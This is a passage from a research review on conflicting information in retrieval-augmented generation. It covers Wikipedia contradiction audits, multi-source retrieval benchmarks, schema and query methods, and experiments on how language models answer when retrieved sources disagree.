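They also give figures by subject, from 17.7% for history down to 5.6% for mathematics. These can't be rates of confirmed contradiction, because even the lowest is above the overall rate of 3.3%. An appendix describes the claims counted as "potentially inconsistent", so the figures are best left out of any estimate.

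The same method showed that there are contradictions in the benchmarks researchers use to test retrieval. In AmbigQA, whose questions are supposed to have a single answer, other content in Wikipedia contradicted the answer in 4.0% of cases. In FEVEROUS, a set of claims for fact-checking, it contradicted 7.3% of the claims marked as supported. One of these concerns François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who was born in 1492 and received the dukedom of Châtellerault in 1515. A Wikipedia table dates the title to 1492. A system that retrieved the table could mark the claim false and lose a point, even though it had read its source correctly.

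To study the types of contradiction, Semnani and colleagues built a larger collection, WikiCollide, with 955 facts that annotators checked by hand. The annotators found 34.7% of these inconsistent, but this isn't a rate for Wikipedia either, because the researchers started with 89,300 facts and used a language model to discard those for which it found no sign of a contradiction. That left 1,880 for the annotators to screen. Of the contradictions, 54.7% are numerical. For example, one article says the architect Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, while his own article gives a birth date that makes him 34. In 42% of the numerical contradictions, the values differ by a single unit, often a year. Another 10.6% of contradictions come from different definitions of the same term.

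Software is still poor at this task. CLAIRE's AUROC on WikiCollide's test set was 75.1%, which is the chance that it rates a random inconsistent fact as more suspicious than a random consistent one. Guessing would score 50%. Many false alarms came from the mismatches that database researchers had described decades earlier. All the systems in the study mixed up people with the same name. For example, one fact in the collection gives Jonathan Browning's birth year as 1859, and the encyclopedia has an article on his father, a gunsmith of the same name born in 1805. Rounding also caused errors. One article converts the five-cent New York subway fare of 1904 to $2 in 2023 money and another to $1.70, a difference that annotators accepted as possible rounding.

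### Comparing the estimates

The 3.3% from CLAIRE and the 61.4% from Kontrast measure different things. Semnani and colleagues drew facts at random and counted one only when a person had confirmed the contradiction. Kontrast counts every imperfect match on questions that benchmark designers selected.

Human review removed about half of the reported contradictions in two audits, rejecting 21 of CLAIRE's 44 flags and half of the editors' tags that Hou and colleagues checked. Nobody has checked Kontrast's "different answer" cases this way. There is still reason to expect more real disagreement between Wikipedia and Wikidata than within Wikipedia, because their schemas differ, but no study has measured a human-confirmed rate across the two.

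Comparing sources can easily create a disagreement that isn't in the sources themselves. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (Cappa, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compared tables from nine Wikipedia articles on geography in five languages. It reports death rates for climbers on K2 of 29.5% in the Chinese edition, 26.5% in the Italian and 26.4% in the German. The German table doesn't contain a rate, so the researchers calculated one from 80 deaths in 302 ascents. The result should round to 26.5%, which means the Italian and German editions agree.

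The paper also reports that Mount Everest is 8,849 metres high in the English edition and 8,848 in another, and attributes the difference to the mountain's growth of about 2 millimetres a year. At that rate it would take 500 years to gain a metre, so a newer survey or different rounding is a likelier cause. The editions' tables also have different columns. In the list of climbers who have reached all fourteen summits above 8,000 metres, only the Dutch table records winter ascents and only the Italian one records gender. Nine articles are too few to estimate how common these differences are.

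### Disagreement in search results

Many RAG systems read the open web, where sources vary far more than within Wikipedia. For a dataset called CONFLICTS, *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) took questions likely to produce disagreement, retrieved the top ten Google results for each and had expert annotators classify what they found. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) gives the totals for its 458 questions:

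| What the annotators found | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | 35.2% |
| Different answers that can all be correct | 115 | 25.1% |
| Conflicting opinions or research results | 115 | 25.1% |
| Outdated information | 62 | 13.5% |
| Misinformation, meaning that some sources are wrong | 5 | 1.1% |

These shares suggest that most disagreement among search results has an innocent explanation, so a system that treated every conflict as a sign of a false source would usually be wrong. The shares themselves don't apply to ordinary searches because of how the questions were chosen.

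The small number for misinformation may understate how common it is. Annotators worked from the search results, so they could recognise a false claim most easily when another result contradicted it. If all ten results repeated the same false claim, or if the only result that addressed the question was false, there would be no conflict to classify. The audits of Wikipedia have the same limitation. An attacker who plants an answer to a question that no other source covers creates no disagreement for these audits to find.

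### Auditing a retrieval corpus

Companies that run RAG systems on their own files would want to find conflicts before users do. In *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, González and Díaz (2026) propose separate checks of the corpus, the passages retrieved for a question, and the answer.

For the corpus check, a language model extracts facts from each document as an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Aconcagua, elevation, 6,961 m". Software then groups the facts by entity and relation and flags any group in which two documents give different values. The consistency score is the share of groups without a flag. The system also records which documents caused each flag so that someone can inspect them.

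González and Díaz tested this on four small corpora they had built. One had five accurate documents and five copies with altered facts, such as a speed of light of 250,000 km/s instead of 299,792. The software flagged 58 of the 882 pairs in that corpus, for a score of 0.93. Because the researchers planted the conflicts, the score does not measure how many conflicts a real company's files contain.

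The method would also produce false alarms on real files. It ignores differences in capital letters and accents, but otherwise treats two values as equal only if they are written identically. If one document gave Larkfield's revenue for calendar 2024 as "$438 million" and another gave it as "€405.6 million", the software would report a conflict even though both state the same fact. González and Díaz acknowledge that missing dates and equivalent wordings can distort the count. The extraction step also missed 6 of the 40 facts that they looked for in the accurate corpus.

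They put the same 25 questions to each corpus, and one person compared every answer with the correct one. For the corpus with altered facts, they present four cases in which the system answered correctly even though the retrieved text contained a contradictory value. For example, it gave the right speed of light although its prompt also included a passage stating 250,000 km/s. Scoring only the final answers would not have revealed these conflicts. Similarity scores did not reveal them either. The retrieved passages were on average more similar to the questions in this corpus than in the other three, because an altered copy is as relevant as the original.

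These four cases also show why the rate at which sources disagree is not the rate of wrong answers. A contradiction affects a user only if they ask about that fact, the retriever returns the wrong version, and the model follows it. Among the audits' figures, the 4.0% for AmbigQA comes closest to what users experience, because it counts questions instead of facts. But it includes questions for which a contradictory statement exists anywhere in Wikipedia, and the retriever may never return that statement.

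## Tests of retrieval across databases, documents and graphs

The audits compared sources one fact at a time, but many questions need several sources at once. A system then has to find the right record in each source and work out which records belong together. *HETERQA* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest tests of this. It has 857 questions about local businesses, each combining two or three of five kinds of source.

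### Five kinds of source for one business

The data come from the review site Yelp. Each business has a row in a table of 79 fields, such as parking, as well as customer reviews, photos and a location. It also has links in a knowledge graph that a language model extracted from the reviews. Answering a question might require finding a business that has parking, lies within 2 km of a certain café and has friendly staff. A correct answer must meet all the conditions.

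Su and colleagues worked backwards from the answers. They first queried the table for a set of businesses, such as all those with parking. Because many fields are empty, they also searched the reviews, photos and graph for other businesses that seemed to have parking. They then took one or two further conditions from one candidate, such as a feature visible in its photos, and removed the candidates that didn't meet them. This left an average of 2.3 correct businesses per question.

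Recall@10 is the share of these correct businesses that a retriever places among its first ten results, averaged over all questions. The best retriever in the test merged the rankings of an embedding model and BM25, then applied a reranker. It scored 32.78%, so it missed about two-thirds of the correct businesses on average. With reranking, the same embedding model alone scored 24.28% and BM25 alone scored 27.21%.

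Letting a language model control the search did not raise recall. Self-RAG, in which the model decides when to retrieve and criticises its own results, reached 25.77% recall and took 108 seconds per question, compared with 5.6 seconds for the best hybrid. It tended to rank its first correct business a little higher. The model used had only 9 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for stronger agents.

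Location explains part of the difficulty. Su and colleagues calculated exact distances and directions to determine the correct answers, but they gave the retrievers each business's location only as text. Matching words or comparing embeddings cannot establish that two places are within 2 km of each other. Of the 857 questions, 459 include a condition on location, so a system with a map index might score much higher.

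Conditions from the graph are also difficult. One type requires places with a "quiet ambience" that are popular with customers who praise desserts. Finding these places depends on links between customers that no single review contains. Adding BM25 raised the recall of DPR, an older embedding model, by 30.0 points on questions that combined the table, reviews and locations, but by only 4.3 points on questions that combined the table, locations and graph.

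Language models also did poorly at selecting the correct businesses from retrieved records. When Su and colleagues gave them the top 30 records, the best combination scored about 16 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly selected businesses.

### Turning every source into text passages

The retrievers in HETERQA search text and embeddings, including embeddings of photos. This is the simplest way to combine sources, because software can write table rows and graph links out as text, index them as passages and search them by similarity without a common schema. But the text may lose the units and year headings, as *Beyond Top-K* found in financial tables, and a similarity search can't perform a join, the database operation that connects records through a shared value.

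*Beyond Similarity Search* (Amin, 2026) tested this with reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The index contained 508,714 passages from the risk sections of 5,210 reports. One question was about the manufacturing and supply-chain risks Moderna had disclosed. The eight highest-ranked passages all discussed supply-chain risks, but none was about Moderna. They came from the reports of Entegris, Hayward Holdings, Open Text, Arrowhead Pharmaceuticals and NVIDIA.

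The system had answered the same question correctly when the index covered a single month of filings. As the corpus grew, it included more passages on the same topic from other companies, and the company's name influenced the embedding too little to outweigh them. Amin used a small encoder that could read only about 1,000 characters of each 1,400-character passage, so a better encoder might improve the results. Amin also expects that filtering by company identifier would very likely solve the problem. Such a filter would restore some of the structure that the conversion to text had removed.

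A filter would not be enough for questions that connect several documents. Suppose an analyst wants to know the subsidiaries and cybersecurity risks of every company where a certain person is a director. The directorship is in an ownership form, the subsidiaries are in an attachment to the annual report, and the risks are in the report itself. Amin found that the surname in the hardest question of this kind appeared in none of the 5,210 risk sections, and that only 1 of 151 subsidiary names appeared in its parent company's risk section. Better ranking cannot find a passage with the whole answer because none exists. A search agent could look for each fact separately, but it would still need something to connect them, such as a company number that appears in all three documents.

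### Building one shared schema

Another approach is to give all the sources a common schema, as database researchers have long done by hand. *Executable Schema Contracts*, by Jonnalagedda and colleagues, describes a system that automates most of this work. It might receive, for example, a spreadsheet of firms that includes Larkfield, a file of subsidiaries and a folder of news articles.

The method first lists every field in the sources, with its identifier, data type, share of missing values and some examples. A language model then proposes types of entity, such as firm and subsidiary, and relationships between them. The model may refer only to listed fields, and software flags any proposal that refers to others. The model processes a representative record first and then a more varied sample, which helps it find rare types.

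The system next looks for keys. It uses ordinary statistics for this, because language models are unreliable at counting. An identity key is a field that distinguishes one entity from another, such as a firm's stock-market ticker. A field qualifies if at least 95% of its values are distinct, or at least 80% if its name looks like that of an identifier. A foreign key is a field whose values refer to records in another source. To find foreign keys, the software compares the sets of values $V_A$ and $V_B$ in two columns:

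$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|V_A \cap V_B|}{\max(|V_A|, |V_B|)}$$

If the spreadsheet has 1,000 tickers and the subsidiary file has 800 parent symbols, all of which occur in the spreadsheet, the overlap is 0.8. The system's confidence in the link is 0.5 plus 0.3 times the overlap, plus 0.15 if the columns have the same name, with a maximum of 0.95. In this example, it is 0.74, or 0.89 if both columns are called "ticker". The system uses this score only to rank possible links, so a low score does not rule one out.

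The system uses these keys to build a knowledge graph. It merges records that have the same identity key. If a type has no such key, it merges records whose embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.85. It then connects records from different sources whose foreign keys match, so Larkfield's row would gain links to its subsidiaries. Every entity keeps a link to the records it came from.

An agent compares each question with the schema to choose a tool. It prefers an exact lookup when the question's conditions match typed fields, such as a ticker and a year. It searches the text for descriptive evidence and follows the graph for questions that involve several linked entities.

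The system can also decline to answer. Before searching, it checks whether the names and dates in the question fall within the range of its data. A question about Larkfield's "latest" revenue would fail this check because it requires current information. After searching, the system checks whether the evidence supports the answer. If not, it tries again with tools it hasn't used, and abstains if those also fail. Each answer that passes gets a confidence score, which is the product of three factors: how directly the system reached the answer, how well the record matched the question and how strongly the evidence supports the answer. A direct lookup (1.0) that matched only part of a name (0.8) and had support from a passage (0.9) would score 0.72.

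On BlendQA, the schema-based system scored 29.3% on exact match, compared with 19.1% for plain retrieval, a gain of 10.2 points. When a language model judged the answers and accepted equivalent wordings, the scores were 70.0% and 51.0%. AtomR, an existing method that breaks a question into elementary lookups, scored 26.7% on exact match, 2.6 points behind the schema-based system. Generic agents trailed by much more with GPT-4.1, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 one of them gained 4.6 points over plain retrieval, compared with 8.0 for the schema-based system.

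Jonnalagedda and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Without the schema to guide its choice of tools, the agent's score on BlendQA fell to 20.0%, about the same as the generic agents. Removing the statistical analysis of keys and links lowered scores by 2.1 to 6.8 points on the four benchmarks they used. The graph helped less consistently. On BlendQA it corrected 10.2% of the answers and introduced errors into 2.2%, but on HybridQA, whose questions combine tables with Wikipedia passages, it corrected 6.4% and introduced errors into 5.9%.

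An automatically built schema can be wrong or incomplete. For 42% of the BlendQA questions, it had no link between the needed sources. The check on field names can't establish that a relationship makes sense. In TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial reports, four of the five versions of the relationship "has value in period" attached years to the wrong kind of entity. One connected the year to a product category, although the value belonged to a financial measure. The list of fields has no dedicated entry for units or reporting periods, so revenue in thousands of dollars and revenue in euros could both pass every check.

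### Merging the wrong entities

A shared graph also depends on deciding which names refer to the same thing, and software can merge too few or too many of them. In *Less is More*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied graphs that language models had extracted from text. They report that popular systems such as LightRAG and Microsoft's GraphRAG rely on simple string matching. In their example, "LLMs", "LLM", "llms", "Large Language Models" and the Spanish "modelos de lenguaje grandes" remain separate entities. A search that reaches one of them can miss facts attached to the others.

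Zheng and colleagues merged such duplicates and used a language model to remove unreliable relationships. Together these steps eliminated about 40% of the entities and relationships and improved the answers of four graph-based systems. The improvement therefore doesn't measure the harm from duplicates alone.

Merging too many entities is harder to notice than merging too few, because it leaves no visible duplicates. *VDGR-RAG* (2026) describes a system for company documents that merges entities whenever their names match. If a corpus mentioned both Larkfield the pump maker and a bakery called Larkfield, the graph would contain one firm with two businesses and two sets of revenue figures. An answer about the pump maker could then cite a genuine document about the bakery. An attacker could exploit the same rule by planting a record under an existing name.

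Developers try to prevent false merges with extra conditions. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction and Robust Evidence Retrieval for Indian Knowledge Systems* (2026) describes a graph with 161,114 nodes, in which two entities can merge if the similarity of their names is at least 0.95, or at least 0.88 when their standardised names agree. A comparison of their summaries can still block the merge. The paper acknowledges that neither kind of similarity proves that two entities are the same. The system in *Auditable Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026) merges entities only when their type, company and time period are compatible. This would keep the two Larkfields separate only if the documents indicate which company each passage is about.

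Errors can also enter the graph during extraction, before any merging. *LinearRAG* (2025) gives the example of the sentence "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity", which a model may turn into a link meaning that he did. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) compared plain retrieval with GFM-RAG, a graph-based system, in a preliminary test on medical questions. GFM-RAG had higher recall (84.3%, against 71.8% for plain retrieval), but the material it retrieved was less relevant (38.5%, against 62.9%). The paper attributes such losses to the way software builds graphs, which leaves some entities duplicated or disconnected and puts contradictory statements in the same graph.

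### Querying each source in its own language

Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *OmniRetrieval* that systems should not convert sources to a common form. A database can add up a column or join two tables, but once its rows are passages in an embedding index, the system can only look for rows that resemble the question. They also cite earlier research in which embeddings clustered by type of source more than by meaning. A question written in prose then tends to retrieve prose, even when the answer is in a table. Scale is another obstacle, since Wikidata holds over 15 billion statements, compared with about 7 million Wikipedia passages in their document collections.

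OmniRetrieval leaves the sources as they are. A language model reads the question and descriptions of all available knowledge bases, then selects up to three. For each one, it writes a query in the source's own language, such as SQL for a relational database or SPARQL for Wikidata. The sources run the queries, and the model selects the relevant results. To add a source, a developer only has to supply a description and a connection.

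Baek and colleagues tested this on 309 knowledge bases: 286 relational databases, 15 graph databases, seven document collections and Wikidata. They drew 300 questions from each of 13 existing datasets. The table shows averages over five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Method | Correct source selected | Retrieval accuracy | Accepted by a model acting as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
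| One source per question | 61.7% | 40.0% | 58.0% |
| OmniRetrieval, up to three sources | 65.7% | 44.3% | 65.9% |
| Correct source supplied | 100% | 61.9% | 74.6% |

Systems that could use only one query language had a retrieval accuracy of 14 to 18%, but they could not query the sources needed for most of the questions. OmniRetrieval's 4.4-point lead over a system that commits to one source is more informative. Even with the correct source, retrieval accuracy was only 61.9%, because the model still had to write a query that returned the right result.

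Baek and colleagues tested the argument against a shared space by putting text versions of the sources into a single embedding index. To make this possible, they had to shrink the graphs, keeping only the items the questions needed and an equal number of random ones. With GPT-5.4, the index scored 23.0% on retrieval accuracy, compared with 46.6% for OmniRetrieval, even though the smaller graphs made the index's task easier. They note that the comparison is not like for like. They also used the same small encoder as Amin, so a better encoder could narrow the gap, but it could not replace operations such as joins.

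### Queries that run and return the wrong answer

A query that names the wrong column still runs, and an ambiguous schema makes this mistake more likely. *Semantic-aware Decoding for Diverse Text-to-SQL under Schema Ambiguity* (2026) defines schema ambiguity as occurring when a clear question can match the schema in more than one way. With tables for books, authors and publishers, "Show German books" could mean books by German authors or books from German publishers. Either query would return a plausible list.

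Ambiguity depends on both the question and the schema. *ARCS* (2026) notes that "New York" can mean a city or a state, but the ambiguity disappears if the database has a column for cities but none for states. Conversely, a precise phrase can become ambiguous if several columns contain similar information.

*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) lists 44 cases of ambiguous questions from its tests. For "Fresno schools", the model selected schools in the city of Fresno, while the expected query selected schools in Fresno County. A question about the driver with the most points was ambiguous because the database had two columns named "points", one for each race and one for the running total. In other cases the model returned a lap time as text when the expected answer was in milliseconds, or a ratio when it was a percentage.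 Mismatches of unit and definition can occur within a single database as well as between databases.

Queries can also connect tables in different ways. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) gives the example of asking a shop's database which ordered items have been shipped. One query connects products to shipments through a table of shipped items and another through the table of orders, and they return different results. A likely reason is that the shop can ship items from the same order separately. If it has sent only one of two items in an order, the query through the orders table may list both.

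Some questions can't be answered by any query on the database. *ABISS* (2026) describes a university database with tables for teachers and courses but nothing to connect them, so it can't show who teaches a given course. A system should decline to answer such a question, but a model may instead query something similar that the schema does contain, as with the passing-yards question in the audit of Wikidata.

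OmniRetrieval's final step offers limited protection against such errors. When the correct source was among several candidates, the model chose it 68 to 75% of the time. The model receives only the query results, and nothing in them marks a wrong number from a valid query as wrong.

### Three approaches on the same filings

Amin compared all three approaches on the SEC filings, using the same language model for each. One searched passages, one wrote SQL queries, and one used a graph that identified companies and their directors by their SEC numbers. Each system answered 20 questions three times. An answer passed only if it was correct and cited a correct filing when the question required a citation.

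| Type of question | Passages | SQL | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that one company disclosed | 3 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Counts and rankings across companies | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Subsidiaries and risks of all companies linked to one person | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Whether a subsidiary also files its own reports | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

The passage-based system got its two zeros because Amin indexed only the risk sections, which don't contain the data for those questions. But it made no false statements by Amin's criteria. It mostly declined to answer or gave no valid citation.

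SQL was best for counting, but it produced all six false statements in the test. In each case, the query treated different people with the same surname as one person. Amin had deliberately included shared surnames, so such errors are probably less common in ordinary use. When Amin improved the description of the schema, the system became more capable but made these errors more often, because the model began to answer questions it had previously declined.

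The graph avoided these mistakes because it distinguished people by their SEC numbers. When asked which jurisdiction had the most subsidiaries, it correctly named Delaware but gave the count as 2,415, the figure for one company, instead of the total of 62,504. It also used 3.6 times as many tokens as SQL. The graph's advantage depends on the SEC's identifiers, and the filings don't give these for subsidiaries. Amin therefore had to match names and could link only 246 of 200,869 subsidiaries to companies that file their own reports.

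The test is small, with one author, one model and 20 questions, and its retry rule favoured the graph. Both query-writing systems could try again when a query failed or returned nothing, but a SQL query that returned too many rows didn't trigger a second attempt. The graph system retried on 19 of 60 attempts, compared with 5 for SQL.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Jonnalagedda, Baek and Amin all tested systems they had designed themselves. Jonnalagedda and colleagues checked that they had not weakened the competing methods, and their rerun of AtomR matched its published score on BlendQA. But their largest lead over AtomR, 19.8 points, was on HybridQA, where every question comes with its own set of sources, a setup they acknowledge AtomR was not designed for. Neither they nor Baek and colleagues tested against the other's system, and they used different questions and measures, so the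 scores can't show whether a shared schema works better than separate query languages.

The benchmarks also mostly assume that the sources agree. Su and colleagues removed businesses from the list of correct answers if too many of their reviews or photos contradicted the question. If the table listed parking but most reviewers complained that there was none, the business would probably be removed. This makes scoring cleaner, but it excludes cases where a system would have to choose between conflicting sources. Amin's graph and database came from the same records, so they could not contradict each other.

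Each question in OmniRetrieval's benchmark has one designated source, so the benchmark tests whether a system can choose a source, not whether it can combine several. The model acting as judge could also accept an answer from a different source if that answer faithfully addressed the question. If one database gave Larkfield's 2024 revenue as $412 million and another as $438 million, the judge could accept either figure, even though they cover different periods.

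## Experiments on how models answer when retrieved passages disagree

Researchers have used two experimental designs to study how language models answer when sources conflict. One gives the model a passage that contradicts its parametric memory, meaning what it learned in training. The other gives it several passages that contradict each other. The difference matters because a model can check a passage against its parametric memory only if it learned the fact in training. For an unfamiliar fact, such as the revenue of a small company, it can only compare the passages.

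### A passage against parametric memory

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions whose answer was a name and replaced that name in the supporting passage with another. For example, if the altered passage named someone other than Vizcarra as Peru's president, a model that still answered "Vizcarra" would be relying on memory. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, cite the study as an example of models relying more on memory than on the passage.

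Tests differ on whether a model should answer with the false name. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024) applied the same substitution to Natural Questions and, like the test of ATLAS, counted the false name as correct. Many later tests count it as an error.

Replacing one name can also leave a passage that contradicts itself, for example if the rest still describes Vizcarra's career. Xie, Zhang and colleagues avoided this in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) by having a language model write a coherent passage supporting the false answer. Models readily adopted the answers in such passages, even when the passages contradicted parametric memory. *ClashEval* (2024) varied how implausible the false value was and measured how often a model replaced a correct answer with it. Models were less likely to adopt a value the further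 it was from the truth.

More recent models behave in much the same way. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Luo and colleagues started with 150 advanced multiple-choice questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept the 86 that had a plausible wrong answer and that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. A language model that wasn't told which answer was correct then wrote a document supporting the wrong one. The study also used Xie and colleagues' questions and FaithEval, a test whose passages contradict common sense or widely known facts.

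On every set except FaithEval, the models chose the document's false answer more often than not. They were most easily misled on psychology. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 kept to the correct answer more often than the other three models.

Only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict. Responses that flagged it were much more likely to give the correct answer, although Gemini and Qwen sometimes flagged it and still followed the document. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their intermediate reasoning than in their answers. Many chat interfaces hide that reasoning by default, so users would not see a conflict noted only there.

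In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues asked the models to use the documents for a task, such as updating a personal blog or drafting an official leaflet. Sonnet 5 often refused when the stakes were high, whereas GPT-5.4 more often did the task and corrected the claim. Nearly all responses flagged the conflict when the documents were least plausible, but only about 25% did when they were most plausible. The models themselves rated plausibility, so experts might have ranked the documents differently.

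The researchers used no system prompt, so a developer's instructions might improve these results. But the models knew the correct answer to every question in the test, and they would probably be even less likely to question a false document about something they had never learned.

### Passages against each other

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) extended the early experiments to several passages. They altered some passages so that these no longer supported an answer, as *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes. The models largely ignored the changes and still answered with a name that appeared in the text.

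In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein studied which web pages persuade a model. They collected pages that argue for opposing answers to contested questions, such as "Is infinite scrolling a good web design technique?" Models favoured pages closely relevant to the question and largely ignored features that people treat as signs of quality, such as scientific references. Retrievers also rank pages by relevance, so a page written to match the question is more likely both to be retrieved and to persuade the model.

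In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) used 100 of these contested questions to test newer models. They gave each model pages from both sides and asked for a three-paragraph report. Software then split the report into single claims and compared each claim with each page. In reports by GPT-5.4-mini, an average of 51.3% of the claims were supported by some pages and contradicted by others. Telling the model to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts lowered this only to 50.4%, and giving it detailed rules lowered it to 50.2%. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised the share from 53.9% to 55.8%.

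The measure may partly explain why the instructions had so little effect. If a report attributes one view to source A and the opposite view to source B, the software may count two contested claims even though the report is balanced. Liu and colleagues call the results suggestive for this reason.

Models may also rely more on one form of source than another. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) combined text with facts from a knowledge graph. With correct evidence, the small model Qwen3-8B gave exactly the expected answer 76.3% of the time. This fell to 52.4% when the conflicting evidence was in the text, and to 7.6% when it was in the graph. This suggests that the model relied much more on the graph, so one wrong entry there could outweigh a correct article. The reason may be that a graph states facts more directly than prose.

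### The right response to each type of conflict

How a model should handle a disagreement depends on its cause. *DRAGged into Conflicts*, whose counts of disagreement among Google results appear above, defines five types of disagreement and a suitable response to each.

| Type | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | The *Titanic* set sail on "10 April 1912" or in "April 1912" | Answer directly, without expressing doubt |
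| Complementary information | The biggest airport by area or by passengers | Combine the answers without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research results | Whether fasting benefits people with diabetes | Summarise each side neutrally |
| Outdated information | How many people have visited the International Space Station | Give the latest figure and, optionally, mention older ones |
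| Misinformation | A false release date for a television series | Ignore the false source |

Annotators separated complementary information from conflicting opinions by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources. Answering this often required more text than a search engine displays. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", Google's snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years, but the full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history. The researchers therefore gave the models longer extracts, along with each page's title, address and, where available, date.

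The researchers tested Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 72B, GPT-4o and three versions of Gemini, the newest being Gemini 2.5 Flash. With an ordinary prompt, the models responded in the suitable way to 59 to 68% of the questions. For questions with a single correct answer, their responses included it 87 to 92% of the time, but a response could include the correct answer and still be unsuitable. For example, one response gave the correct premiere date for the fifth season of the series *Prison Break*, 4 April 2017, but added that the season "was released on May 30, 2017", which came from a mistaken source.

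When the researchers told the models which type of conflict the sources contained, the share of suitable responses rose to 88 to 91%. On their own, the models identified the type correctly for only 53 to 65% of the questions. Even so, asking a model to predict the type before answering raised the share of suitable responses by an average of 9 percentage points. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with intermediate reasoning.

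| Type | Ordinary prompt | Model predicts the type first | Correct type supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

The improvement on conflicting opinions accounts for the model's entire overall gain. With the ordinary prompt, it had often presented only one side or heavily favoured one. When the sources agreed, predicting the type of conflict made the responses slightly worse, since a model asked to identify a conflict may report one that isn't there.

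Another language model judged whether each response was suitable, and it matched human judgments on 89 of 100 examples. Newer models may classify conflicts more accurately, but correct classification alone seems insufficient for outdated information and misinformation. Even when given the correct conflict type, the answering model failed on about a fifth of these questions, since knowing that one source is false doesn't show which one it is.

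### Ambiguity, misinformation and noise together

A search can return several types of conflict at once. *Who's Who* (2024) describes WhoQA, a test of one type, in which passages disagree only because they concern different people or things with the same name. Each question is about a property that all the namesakes have, such as a date of birth, so every passage supports a correct answer.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) added false and irrelevant documents to questions of this kind. Suppose a user asks when Michael Jordan was born. The basketball player was born in 1963 and the professor Michael I. Jordan in 1956, so a good answer gives both years. If the researchers add a third document about the basketball player, with his birth year changed to 1998, the answer should stay the same.

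Their dataset, RAMDocs, has 500 such questions with an average of 2.2 correct answers and 5.5 documents each. One to three documents support each correct answer. Up to two documents contain a false answer, and up to two more are irrelevant or of poor quality. A response passes only if it includes every correct answer and none of the false ones.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues compared three ways of using the documents. The simplest puts them all in one prompt. Astute RAG, an earlier method, has the model write out information from its training, sorts that text and the documents into groups whose contents agree, and answers from the most reliable group. Their own method, MADAM-RAG, sets up a debate between copies of the same model.

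In MADAM-RAG, each copy of the language model receives one document and answers from that document alone. Another call to the model, the aggregator, compares the answers, decides which ones concern different people and writes a summary with reasons. The copies receive the summary and can revise their answers. This repeats until no copy changes its answer, or for at most three rounds. Because each document has its own copy, the answer from a single page about a professor may be kept even when several other pages are about a basketball player with the same name.

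| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 5.8% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| All documents in one prompt | 32.6% | 20.6% | 25.0% |
| Astute RAG | 31.8% | 20.8% | 13.0% |
| MADAM-RAG | 34.4% | 26.4% | 28.0% |

Debate scored highest with all three models, but it beat a single prompt by only 1.8 to 5.8 points. For a question with an average number of documents, three full rounds of debate take about 20 model calls instead of one.

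Astute RAG can reduce errors from one type of conflict while increasing errors from another. On a part of FaithEval where each question has one correct answer and some documents are false, it raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 21.0% to 34.0%. On AmbigDocs, where several answers are correct, it lowered the score from 51.5% to 15.0%. Astute RAG chooses one cluster of documents that agree, which removes false documents but also correct answers about other people with the same name.

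Wang, Prasad and colleagues also varied the number of documents supporting each answer. In one test, every document was accurate and each question had two correct answers. One answer had a single supporting document. As the number supporting the other rose from one to three, the single-prompt method's accuracy fell by up to 8%. In another test, each correct answer had one supporting document, and the researchers added up to three documents that gave the same false answer. Accuracy fell by 46% for both the single prompt and Astute RAG. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell but remained the highest.

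Debate between copies of a model gives them no new information about the documents. If two documents list different birth years for a basketball player, the copies can judge only by their shared memory, the wording and the number of documents that support each year, all of which can mislead.

### Classifying the conflict before answering

In *ConflictRAG*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses a separate rule for each type of conflict. It compares the retrieved documents in pairs, so five documents require ten comparisons. A small classifier judges whether each pair conflicts, and a language model takes over when the classifier's confidence is below 0.7. If the documents come from different periods, the system prioritizes the latest. If they express opinions, it presents all the views with their sources.

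For factual contradictions, the system tries to choose the most credible source. A language model scores each document from 0 to 1 on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. The system then calculates a weight for each criterion *j*:

$$w_j = \frac{1 - E_j}{\sum_{k} (1 - E_k)}$$

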